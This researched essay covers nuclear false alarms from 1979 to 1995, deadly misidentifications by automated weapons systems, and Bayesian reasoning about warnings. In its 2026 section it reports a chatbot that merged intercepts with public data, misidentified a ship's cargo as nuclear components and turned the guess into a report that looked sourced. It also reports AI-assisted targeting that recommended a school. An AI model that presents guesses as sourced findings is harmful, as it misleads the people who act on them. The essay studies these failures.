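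Bowsher also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts still processed data differently and could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had removed only about half of the differences. Disagreement between screens had helped officers catch an error in June 1980, because they could check the screens against the sensors. That check cannot show which of two programs is right when they disagree about the same sensor data. The Air Force planned to replace the computers by 1987, but GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no part of the Air Force's five modernisation programmes was yet in operation.

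## How were Soviet and Russian false alarms caught?

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from test software and a faulty chip, so officers could identify them as false by checking the satellites and radars directly. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system itself reported missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty had much less information to check the report against.

### Satellites that looked sideways

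A 1972 Soviet plan called for satellites to detect launches and radars to confirm them independently. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes the satellites, called Oko ("eye"). Each followed a long, narrow orbit that took it nearly 40,000 kilometres from the earth. From the top of the orbit, it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle across the edge of the planet, so a rising missile would appear as a bright spot against black space. American satellites looked down and had to detect missiles against sunlit cloud and ground, which Oko's sensors could not do. The sideways view also passed through a lot of air, which absorbed most of the reflected sunlight. With this view, the Soviet Union accepted a delay in detection, because the air also hid the missile for the first minute or so of its flight.

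One satellite could watch the missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous cover needed at least four. The design allowed for nine, so that several could watch at once and sunlight was unlikely to blind them all. By Podvig's count, seven were working when the system entered service in 1982, and the number first reached nine in 1987, though some accounts put nine in orbit in 1983. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

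The radars could not see a warhead until it rose above the horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites extended this to perhaps 30. So for roughly the first half of a missile's flight, the Soviets had to judge whether a satellite warning was real without help from the radars. According to the Sun Journal, the leaders had about 12 minutes to wake up, reach a telephone, take in the report and decide.

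### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite control centre south of Moscow. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) he recalled a siren and a large red screen showing the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* gives five launches after the first, but most accounts give five in all.

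The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit. Forden and his co-authors calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, if extended into space, would have hit the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds acted as mirrors. These clouds were also above much of the air that was supposed to absorb the light. Engineers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but it let in a great deal. As different clouds reflected the sun, the computer counted new launches.

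Forden and colleagues present reflected sunlight as a good guess at the cause of the alarm. According to the South China Morning Post, the official inquiry also blamed it, and Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle such reflections.

Petrov had several reasons for doubt, some better than others. The main one was the number of missiles. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and he could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five.

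He also knew the system well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time adjusting Oko's programs. He knew that the military had put Oko into service before it was ready. This was a sound reason for caution, since false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) pointed out when China was considering building one. The strength of the alert also bothered him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions.

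Other operators told him they had seen no missiles. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, while *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) mentions a lack of confirmation from telescopes. These operators may have been the staff who watched pictures from the satellites' smaller telescopes, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel. If so, their check was useful but only partly independent, because their pictures came from the same satellites.

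The absence of missiles on ground radar was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, though most accounts include it among Petrov's reasons. Missiles from Montana would not have come into the radars' view for about 15 minutes. If Petrov decided within the first ten minutes, as his account suggests, the radar screens would have been empty in a real attack too.

Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and told the South China Morning Post that if he had used only his brain, he would have had to report a real strike.

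Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, praised Petrov at first. Investigators then pressed Petrov about why he had not written everything down at the time, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He thought they wanted a scapegoat, because rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's influential designers. Programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections, and in 1984 the Soviet Union stationed a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the missile fields from a second angle. Forden and colleagues treat the new satellite as a response to the alarm. That may be partly right, but Podvig's history shows that Moscow had registered the orbital position in 1981, before the alarm.

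### If Petrov had confirmed the attack

The BBC's article says Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had passed the warning on. It also says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, which is misleading, since he rang headquarters to report a fault. He could not have kept the alarm to himself if, as Russia Matters reports, the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, the military's central command. Forden and colleagues consider this possible because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. His contribution was to tell these officers that their data were wrong.

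Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch. The air defence forces, the General Staff and the political leadership would each have assessed the alarm in turn. If all of them had believed it, the leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which would only have made it possible to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have come after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Chatham House, a British research institute, claims only that Petrov's report may have averted a preliminary command.

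Podvig's version is more convincing because it rests on how the Soviet command system worked, whereas the accounts that predict certain retaliation mostly assume that Moscow would fire on warning. By the time the leaders had gathered, any real missiles should also have been visible to the radars, which would have found none. But Podvig is describing the standard procedure, and he acknowledges in an article with Forden and Postol that it is unclear what launch arrangements were in force that night. In a year when Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, a preliminary command would have brought their forces one step closer to firing and made an error at the next step more dangerous.

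### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off Norway, to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Scientists often launched rockets from Andøya, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than usual and looked on radar like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile.

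Forden and colleagues explain, stage by stage, why the rocket resembled a Trident missile. It dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into the radar's coverage, trailing the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident on its second stage, and shed its nose cone at about the point where a Trident would.

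The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded the Russian radars just before a larger attack. If submarines in the Atlantic had then fired, their missiles could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them.

The scientists had notified about thirty countries, including Russia, of the launch. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts of what happened next. One Russian newspaper explained that the notice gave the place of the launch but not the time, which depended on the weather. But the notice never reached the radar crews, so a more precise one would not have helped them.

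Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system, including the nuclear briefcase that linked President Boris Yeltsin to his commanders. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's flight with his defence minister and generals "from beginning to end". The alert reportedly ended about ten minutes after the radars picked up the rocket, when it was near its highest point.

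Russian leaders could discount the threat because a blinding strike made sense only if a larger attack followed, and their satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields. The satellite fleet was then at full strength by Podvig's count, so satellites of the type that caused the 1983 alarm probably helped to end this one. They could not detect launches from submarines, though, which Forden and colleagues suggest may be why the Russians tracked the rocket for so long.

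Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig told Russia Matters that he would give it three out of ten. He thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase a day later. Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya had made his army look weak. The officers who ran the warning system also had a motive, because they were resisting a takeover by the missile forces.

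Sources disagree even on how far the alert spread. EUCOM, the US military command in Europe, says that submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation, but Sokov heard that the alert did not reach the launch crews at missile bases. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, wrote that "we believe" Yeltsin's officers told him he had to launch, which is thin support for so serious a claim. Podvig's doubts about the briefcase are also partly inference, but his main point does not depend on them. He argues that the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to one missile, and that relations with Washington were good enough for officials to take their time.

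### What did the human in the loop contribute?

People often cite Petrov as proof that a human in the loop, a person who must approve or pass on what a machine reports, saved the world. He did have knowledge that the computer's programs did not use. They tested whether a patch of infrared light looked like a rocket motor, but not whether five missiles made sense as the start of a war or whether a system less than a year into service deserved a rating of "highest". He had to rely far more than the American officers did on his own sense of what was plausible.

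However, judging an alarm by its plausibility can mislead. Petrov reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, but twelve years later Russian officers had to consider whether a single missile was the start of one. His reasoning would also have failed if sunlight had triggered hundreds of false launch warnings, or if the false attack had looked as realistic as the one simulated at NORAD in 1979.

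Petrov believed that another officer would have raised the alarm. He said he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. The rules also required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer's readouts, so an officer who followed them strictly would only have delayed its report. But false alarms were common enough for the Soviet military to have procedures for checking them, and any officer could have noticed that five missiles was a small number. Nobody can test Petrov's belief, but his knowledge of the software and his willingness to depart from instructions were probably unusual.

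The American crews of June 1980 are a useful comparison. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that Strategic Air Command alerted its bomber crews again on 6 June, although everybody knew by then that the system was producing errors. The alert lasted 13 minutes after the command posts ended their conference, though false numbers kept appearing for ten of those minutes. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees nothing. The crews worked through checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and the checklists gave them no way to record that they did not trust the display. He asks readers to imagine an AI system's assessment on the screen in place of the random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer.

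Petrov's own report also left out his uncertainty. He thought the alarm was as likely to be real as false, but he told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. If the attack had been real, his leaders would have lost some of the few minutes they had to respond, and he would now be an example of human error. He could have reported that the computer showed five missiles and that he doubted it. That would have given the General Staff a more accurate picture, which they could have checked against the radars a few minutes later.

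## When have people acted on a wrong automated assessment?

In every known nuclear false alarm, somebody rejected the warning before anyone launched a weapon, but crews and commanders have acted on wrong assessments with conventional weapons. An American cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, American air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and American missiles hit a school in Iran in February 2026. That spring, American forces were about to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error. Computers played a different part in each case, and the US government has published no findings on their part in the school strike.

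### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at what he believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards his ship. The plane was Flight 655, an Airbus climbing on its normal route to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

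The official report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the ship's data recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off and was at about 12,000 feet, flying at about 380 knots, when the ship fired. Crew members testified that it was speeding up and had descended to about 7,800 feet.

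The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iran had since moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator on the Vincennes briefly picked up a military code from a transponder, the device on an aircraft that replies to radar signals. He had probably left his equipment set to the airport area and caught a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending only a civilian code, but crew members across the ship's combat centre began calling it an F-14. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide. The ship broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots could not hear, and nobody answered.

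A reused track number may explain the report that the airliner was descending. Aegis numbers every aircraft it tracks, and ships exchange their tracks by data link. The Vincennes at first tracked the airliner as 4474, while USS Sides, a smaller ship nearby, tracked it as 4131. The computer matched both tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

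*The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this mix-up as one possible cause of the confusion. The speed in the reply supports this explanation, because 450 knots was well above the airliner's speed, and expectation alone would hardly have produced the speed of a different aircraft. But the mix-up can't be the whole explanation. The cruiser's own radar still showed 4131 climbing, as Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* notes, yet Fogarty found that one operator kept calling out a falling altitude in the last minute. He concluded that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

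Checking the aircraft's altitude would have revealed the error, but the display made this harder than it should have been. The large screens in the combat centre did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small numerical display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

David Carlson, the captain of Sides, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing, noticed that it gave off none of an F-14's radar signals, and judged it to be an airliner. He didn't tell Rogers because he assumed that the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had better information. It did, but its crew wasn't using that information.

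When parts of Fogarty's report leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat. That account is fair about the radar but understates the faults in the rest of the system, which changed an aircraft's track number in the middle of a fight and left its altitude off the main screens. The Navy was also investigating itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary and Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer, presented a 53-page public version of the report in August 1988. Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

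### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system that can hit both aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar tracks by features such as speed, height and direction, and shows the crew a symbol for the type of threat. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) cites the losses as errors that happened "despite human operators being in the loop".

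The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew queried its transponder, got no reply and fired.

Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated and found several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the designers wanted to cover the many types in use worldwide, and a jet descending towards its airfield could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the usual links to a headquarters that could have told them about returning aircraft. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on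 recognising false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

The crew had very little evidence that the computer was wrong, so this is not a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite such evidence. The one check available to them, the transponder, seemed to support the computer's assessment, since a missile would not have replied either.

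The same confusion also put Patriot crews in danger. Shortly after the Tornado's loss, a radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April Patriot computers reported a ballistic missile where there was only the F/A-18. According to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. The people in the loop had in effect approved the shot without knowing it.

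The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It identified three main shortcomings:

- The system for identifying friendly aircraft by transponder had performed poorly. Exercises had already exposed this, and nobody had fixed it.
- Air defence units did not share enough information to build a common picture of what was in the sky.
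- Patriot's operating procedures, displays and software did not suit the war it was in. Its designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic system makes sense because a crew would have no time to consider each target.

By the board's count, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war in Iraq, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks. Iraq's air force did not fly, so any aircraft a battery tracked was friendly. Even if misclassifications were very rare, at least one was likely among so many flights. The board wanted crews to have more control over the system.

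But it also judged that Patriot had done well against the missiles. A crew that had learned to hesitate might have spared the Tornado but let a missile hit a headquarters full of soldiers. The designers had set the threshold for a war with many missiles, and nobody changed it for this one, which had few.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

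The missiles hit their chosen target, so the error came before the launch. What is known about it comes from journalists who spoke to officials. Bloomberg's investigation, which Erfan summarises, cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than the officials, who named AI as only one of several causes.

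Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds that officials had ignored warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, so it may have had this information all along.

The targeting software was Maven, made by the American company Palantir. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* cites Bloomberg's claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in this answer, but the two claims are compatible. A program can work as intended and still recommend a school if its data describe the building as something else.

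Outdated records are hard to catch because they were once correct. Suppose an analyst correctly lists a building as a barracks, but the army later moves out and a school moves in. The coordinates are still right, and the old photograph still shows a barracks. A program that assesses the entry will find nothing inconsistent in it. Neither will a second program or an officer who consults the same file, so their approval adds no evidence that the entry is still correct. In 1980, warning crews could check a false display against live radar reports. The equivalent check for a building on a target list is a new photograph or a telephone call to somebody who knows the town.

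An outdated target list leads to more mistaken strikes as the number of strikes grows, even if the software adds no mistakes of its own. As a hypothetical example, if one building in 200 on a list passes from military to civilian use each year, and nobody has checked the list for five years, about 2.5 per cent of the entries are wrong. An air force that strikes 20 buildings on the list each day can expect to hit a wrong one every other day. One that strikes 1,000 a day can expect to hit about 25 wrong ones daily.

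Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Giving each target a fresh half-hour check that day would have taken about 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which is not many for a force of this size. Staff could also have prepared and checked many of the targets long before the war. The speed of the strikes therefore doesn't prove that nobody had time to check the targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He blamed the long decline of targeting as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

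Nobody has established how much the AI contributed. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also said a human makes the final decision. Neither man claimed to know what happened in this strike. Even if a human did make the decision, that official may have had no information beyond what Maven displayed.

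The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. The Pentagon had not released the results by 26 November. In September three senior Democratic senators asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give their inspectors general unrestricted access. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the senators' concern about "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data". The senators cited press reports, so their letter is not further evidence that the reports are true.

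The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its targeting rules and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence, although the military has not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. More verification is the right response to stale data, and a program could compare thousands of old entries with recent images far faster than analysts could. This will help only if the images are recent, because a program that checked the target list against the archive it was built from would have approved the school.

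### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation was due to start, officials checked the report more closely and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN made the story public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

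The analyst who wrote the report worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and, by CNN's account, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its list of cargo). The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

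CNN has not published the report, but a hypothetical example shows how a report's format can make a guess look like a sourced finding. Suppose a ship's manifest lists "machine parts", an intercepted call mentions the firm that shipped them, and a website links a firm with a similar name to uranium enrichment. A chatbot combines these and answers that the parts are probably for enrichment. The manifest and the call are evidence, but the website may concern a different firm, and the answer is a guess. The finished report may then state that the ship is carrying enrichment components and attribute this to signals intelligence and other sources, although none of them supports the claim.

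A commander who reads such a sentence cannot see that a program supplied the link. The exchange would have been recognisable as a chatbot conversation in a chat window, but readers of a standard report assume that a trained person has read and weighed the intercepts. The mention of secret sources gives the claim more authority, and few readers are allowed to see the raw intercepts to check it. American intelligence agencies have written standards that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgement, but a language model can produce the required wording without anybody having done that work.

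The format of messages also hid the source of earlier false warnings, in NORAD's line tests of 1980 and in the London KGB station's reports to Moscow. But NORAD's faulty chip produced numbers that made no sense, and a sceptical reader in Moscow might have recognised a story from the press. A chatbot's error can be harder to spot because it is well written and fits the question the analyst asked.

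The missing check was simply to ask, before sending aircraft, what the claim about the cargo was based on. Officials discovered the error once they asked. According to CNN, different parts of the military use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

All the public evidence comes from CNN's unnamed sources, and not every source supports every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage that gives the number of sources for each detail. Four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence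 highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) adds that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

Many other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their coverage doesn't confirm it. Some details also changed. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment, while Schuler reports that it did not respond. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovers that AI generated the report, but in CNN's text the analyst had written the report. People can make that kind of mistake without a chatbot, and a reader who saw only the later article would have no reason to suspect it.

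The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement, and an earlier case suggests treating it with some caution. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Beijing was furious, but there was no fighting. However, that search took place in port after weeks of diplomacy, and an armed boarding at sea in the middle of a war could have gone wrong much faster. The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies could be wrong about a Chinese cargo long before chatbots existed.

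### Where the errors lay

The table sorts the four cases by the main error and by what let it through. The entries for Minab and the Chinese ship depend on press reports.

| Case | Main error | What let it through | Where better information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Expectation: the crew believed an F-14 was attacking | Presentation: a reused number, and no altitude on the main screens | The cruiser's own radar, and USS Sides |
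| Patriot (the Tornado) | Classification: criteria too broad for the war in Iraq | Expectation: training to trust the system | Headquarters, which the battery had no working link to |
| Minab | Data: an outdated description of the site | Too little checking before the strike | A note identifying the site as a school |
| Chinese ship | Classification: a chatbot misidentified the cargo | Presentation: a standard report hid where the claim came from | The intelligence behind the report |

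A remedy for one of these errors can fail to prevent the others. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado, but no classifier would have helped on the Vincennes, where the radar data were already correct. Newer photographs might have saved the school, but they would not have shown what was inside a ship. Requiring human approval for the use of force would have changed little, because Rogers and the Tornado's attackers approved it, and someone probably did at Minab too.

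More time would have helped some of these people more than others. Rogers had less than four minutes and the Patriot crew had about one, so they could only have checked information that was already on the screen or a few seconds away. The analyst with the chatbot faced no incoming missile, and the officials who stopped the boarding evidently had time to trace the claim. For reports of that kind, waiting for a proper check does less harm than boarding the wrong ship.

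These cases also make the nuclear record less reassuring. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 were not under fire, and none of them could have launched a nuclear weapon on his own authority. All four conventional cases happened in combat or during a war, when it was reasonable to expect an attack, and Rogers and the Patriot crew could fire on their own authority. If a nuclear false alarm came during a conventional war, the officers would have the same reasons to believe it, though a president would still have to order a launch.

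Knowing about past accidents has not prevented new ones. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired at two American jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, and the cruiser's crew had tagged the jets as "unknown". Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the link and the transponder system were working. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Washington Times, 2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal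 officer elsewhere in the strike group. The officer noticed the blue marking of a friendly aircraft on a contact that the cruiser was treating as an incoming missile.

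## How much should one warning change a leader's mind?

The crews who shot down the Iranian airliner and the British Tornado had reason to expect an attack before any machine reported one. Such expectations can matter as much as the report. Bayes' rule, which Cynthia Grabo recommended to warning analysts, shows how to combine the two.

### One alarm

In its odds form, the rule is a single multiplication:

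odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the warning is when there is an attack than when there is no attack.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. The prior odds, before any alarm, are 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, which is 990. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.0099, so after one alarm the chance of an attack is about 1 per cent.

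Counting days gives the same answer. Over 100,000 days, the sensor would raise about 100 false alarms and would almost certainly detect the one real attack. A leader who hears an alarm cannot tell which of the 101 alarms it is. The 99 per cent figure misleads people because it is the chance of an alarm during an attack, while the leader needs the chance of an attack given an alarm.

A 1 per cent chance of nuclear attack is still a thousand times the usual level. It justifies waking people up and checking other sensors, but it is a very weak reason to fire anything.

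When attacks are very rare, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends largely on the false alarm rate. A sensor that detected 99.99 per cent of attacks would still leave that chance at about 1 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 1 day in 100,000 would raise it to about 50 per cent.

### A second sensor

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, the leader multiplies the odds by 990 again. They rise from 0.0099 to about 9.8, which is a chance of 91 per cent.

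Now suppose that half of the things that cause a false alarm in the first sensor also cause one in the second, perhaps because both are infrared satellites observing the same sunlit clouds. When the first sensor raises a false alarm, the second does too half the time, instead of 1 time in 1,000. The second alarm's likelihood ratio falls from 990 to 0.99 divided by 0.5, or about 2, and the chance of an attack after both alarms is only about 2 per cent.

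Two alarms from two good sensors would look the same to the leader whether or not the sensors tend to make the same errors. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this either, because engineers have to compare the two sensors' errors to see any overlap. They would have few errors to compare, since a sensor with one false alarm in 1,000 days produces about four in ten years. Two AI programs that learned from much the same text may also make the same errors.

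If a second, independent sensor reports nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. This holds only if the sensor would have detected a real attack by then, which the Soviet radars could not have done in the first minutes of Petrov's alarm.

### When leaders already expect an attack

Suppose leaders already believe that the chance of an attack today is 1 in 100. One alarm from the original sensor then raises their estimate to 91 per cent, which took two independent alarms before. Their higher starting estimate has the same effect as the first of those alarms.

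| Chance before | Evidence | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms from independent sensors | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two alarms, but the sensors share half their false alarms | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | One alarm, while an independent sensor stays silent | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | One alarm, with false alarms ten times as common | 50% |

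In a real crisis a higher starting estimate may be justified, but it may also have come from another flawed warning system. Suppose an intelligence programme like RYaN has persuaded leaders to raise their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. That increase would be justified only if the programme's reports were about 1,000 times more likely before an attack than at other times. If they were only twice as likely, the estimate should have risen to 1 in 50,000, and one alarm would then raise it to about 2 per cent. Starting from 1 in 100, the leaders would instead believe after the same alarm that an attack was nearly certain, even though the sensor had worked exactly as its engineers promised.

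A crisis can also make the sensor less reliable. Both sides hold more exercises and test more missiles, and nervous operators report things they would normally ignore. If false alarms become ten times as common, the likelihood ratio falls to 99, and one alarm raises a starting estimate of 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

### Weighing probability against cost

A probability alone doesn't tell a leader what to do. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a method it called comparative risk assessment, after criticising the American estimates of 1984 for their confidence that Soviet leaders did not fear an attack. Analysts would first write out each plausible explanation of what they were seeing. For the Soviet behaviour of the early 1980s the board suggested three:

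- Soviet leaders were using propaganda and deception to slow the American military build-up and divide the United States from its allies.
- Factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the American threat in a power struggle, or to excuse a poor economy.
- Soviet leaders believed that the United States was seeking superiority and might strike first.

Analysts would then give each explanation a rough probability, such as "slightly better than even", and judge the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The board conceded that in 1984 a reasonable analyst might have ranked one of the first two explanations highest, though it thought this would have been a mistake. But dismissing a real Soviet fear was the greater risk, because Washington might then go on holding exercises that looked like preparations for an attack. Wrongly believing that Moscow was afraid was unlikely to lead Washington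 to do anything that made war more likely.

The board drew on a study that a review panel had written for the director of the CIA in December 1983. The panel examined failed intelligence estimates, blamed an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting," and wanted every estimate to list future events that would change its conclusions. The board also warned analysts against making their assessments so bland that readers couldn't tell what the conclusions were.

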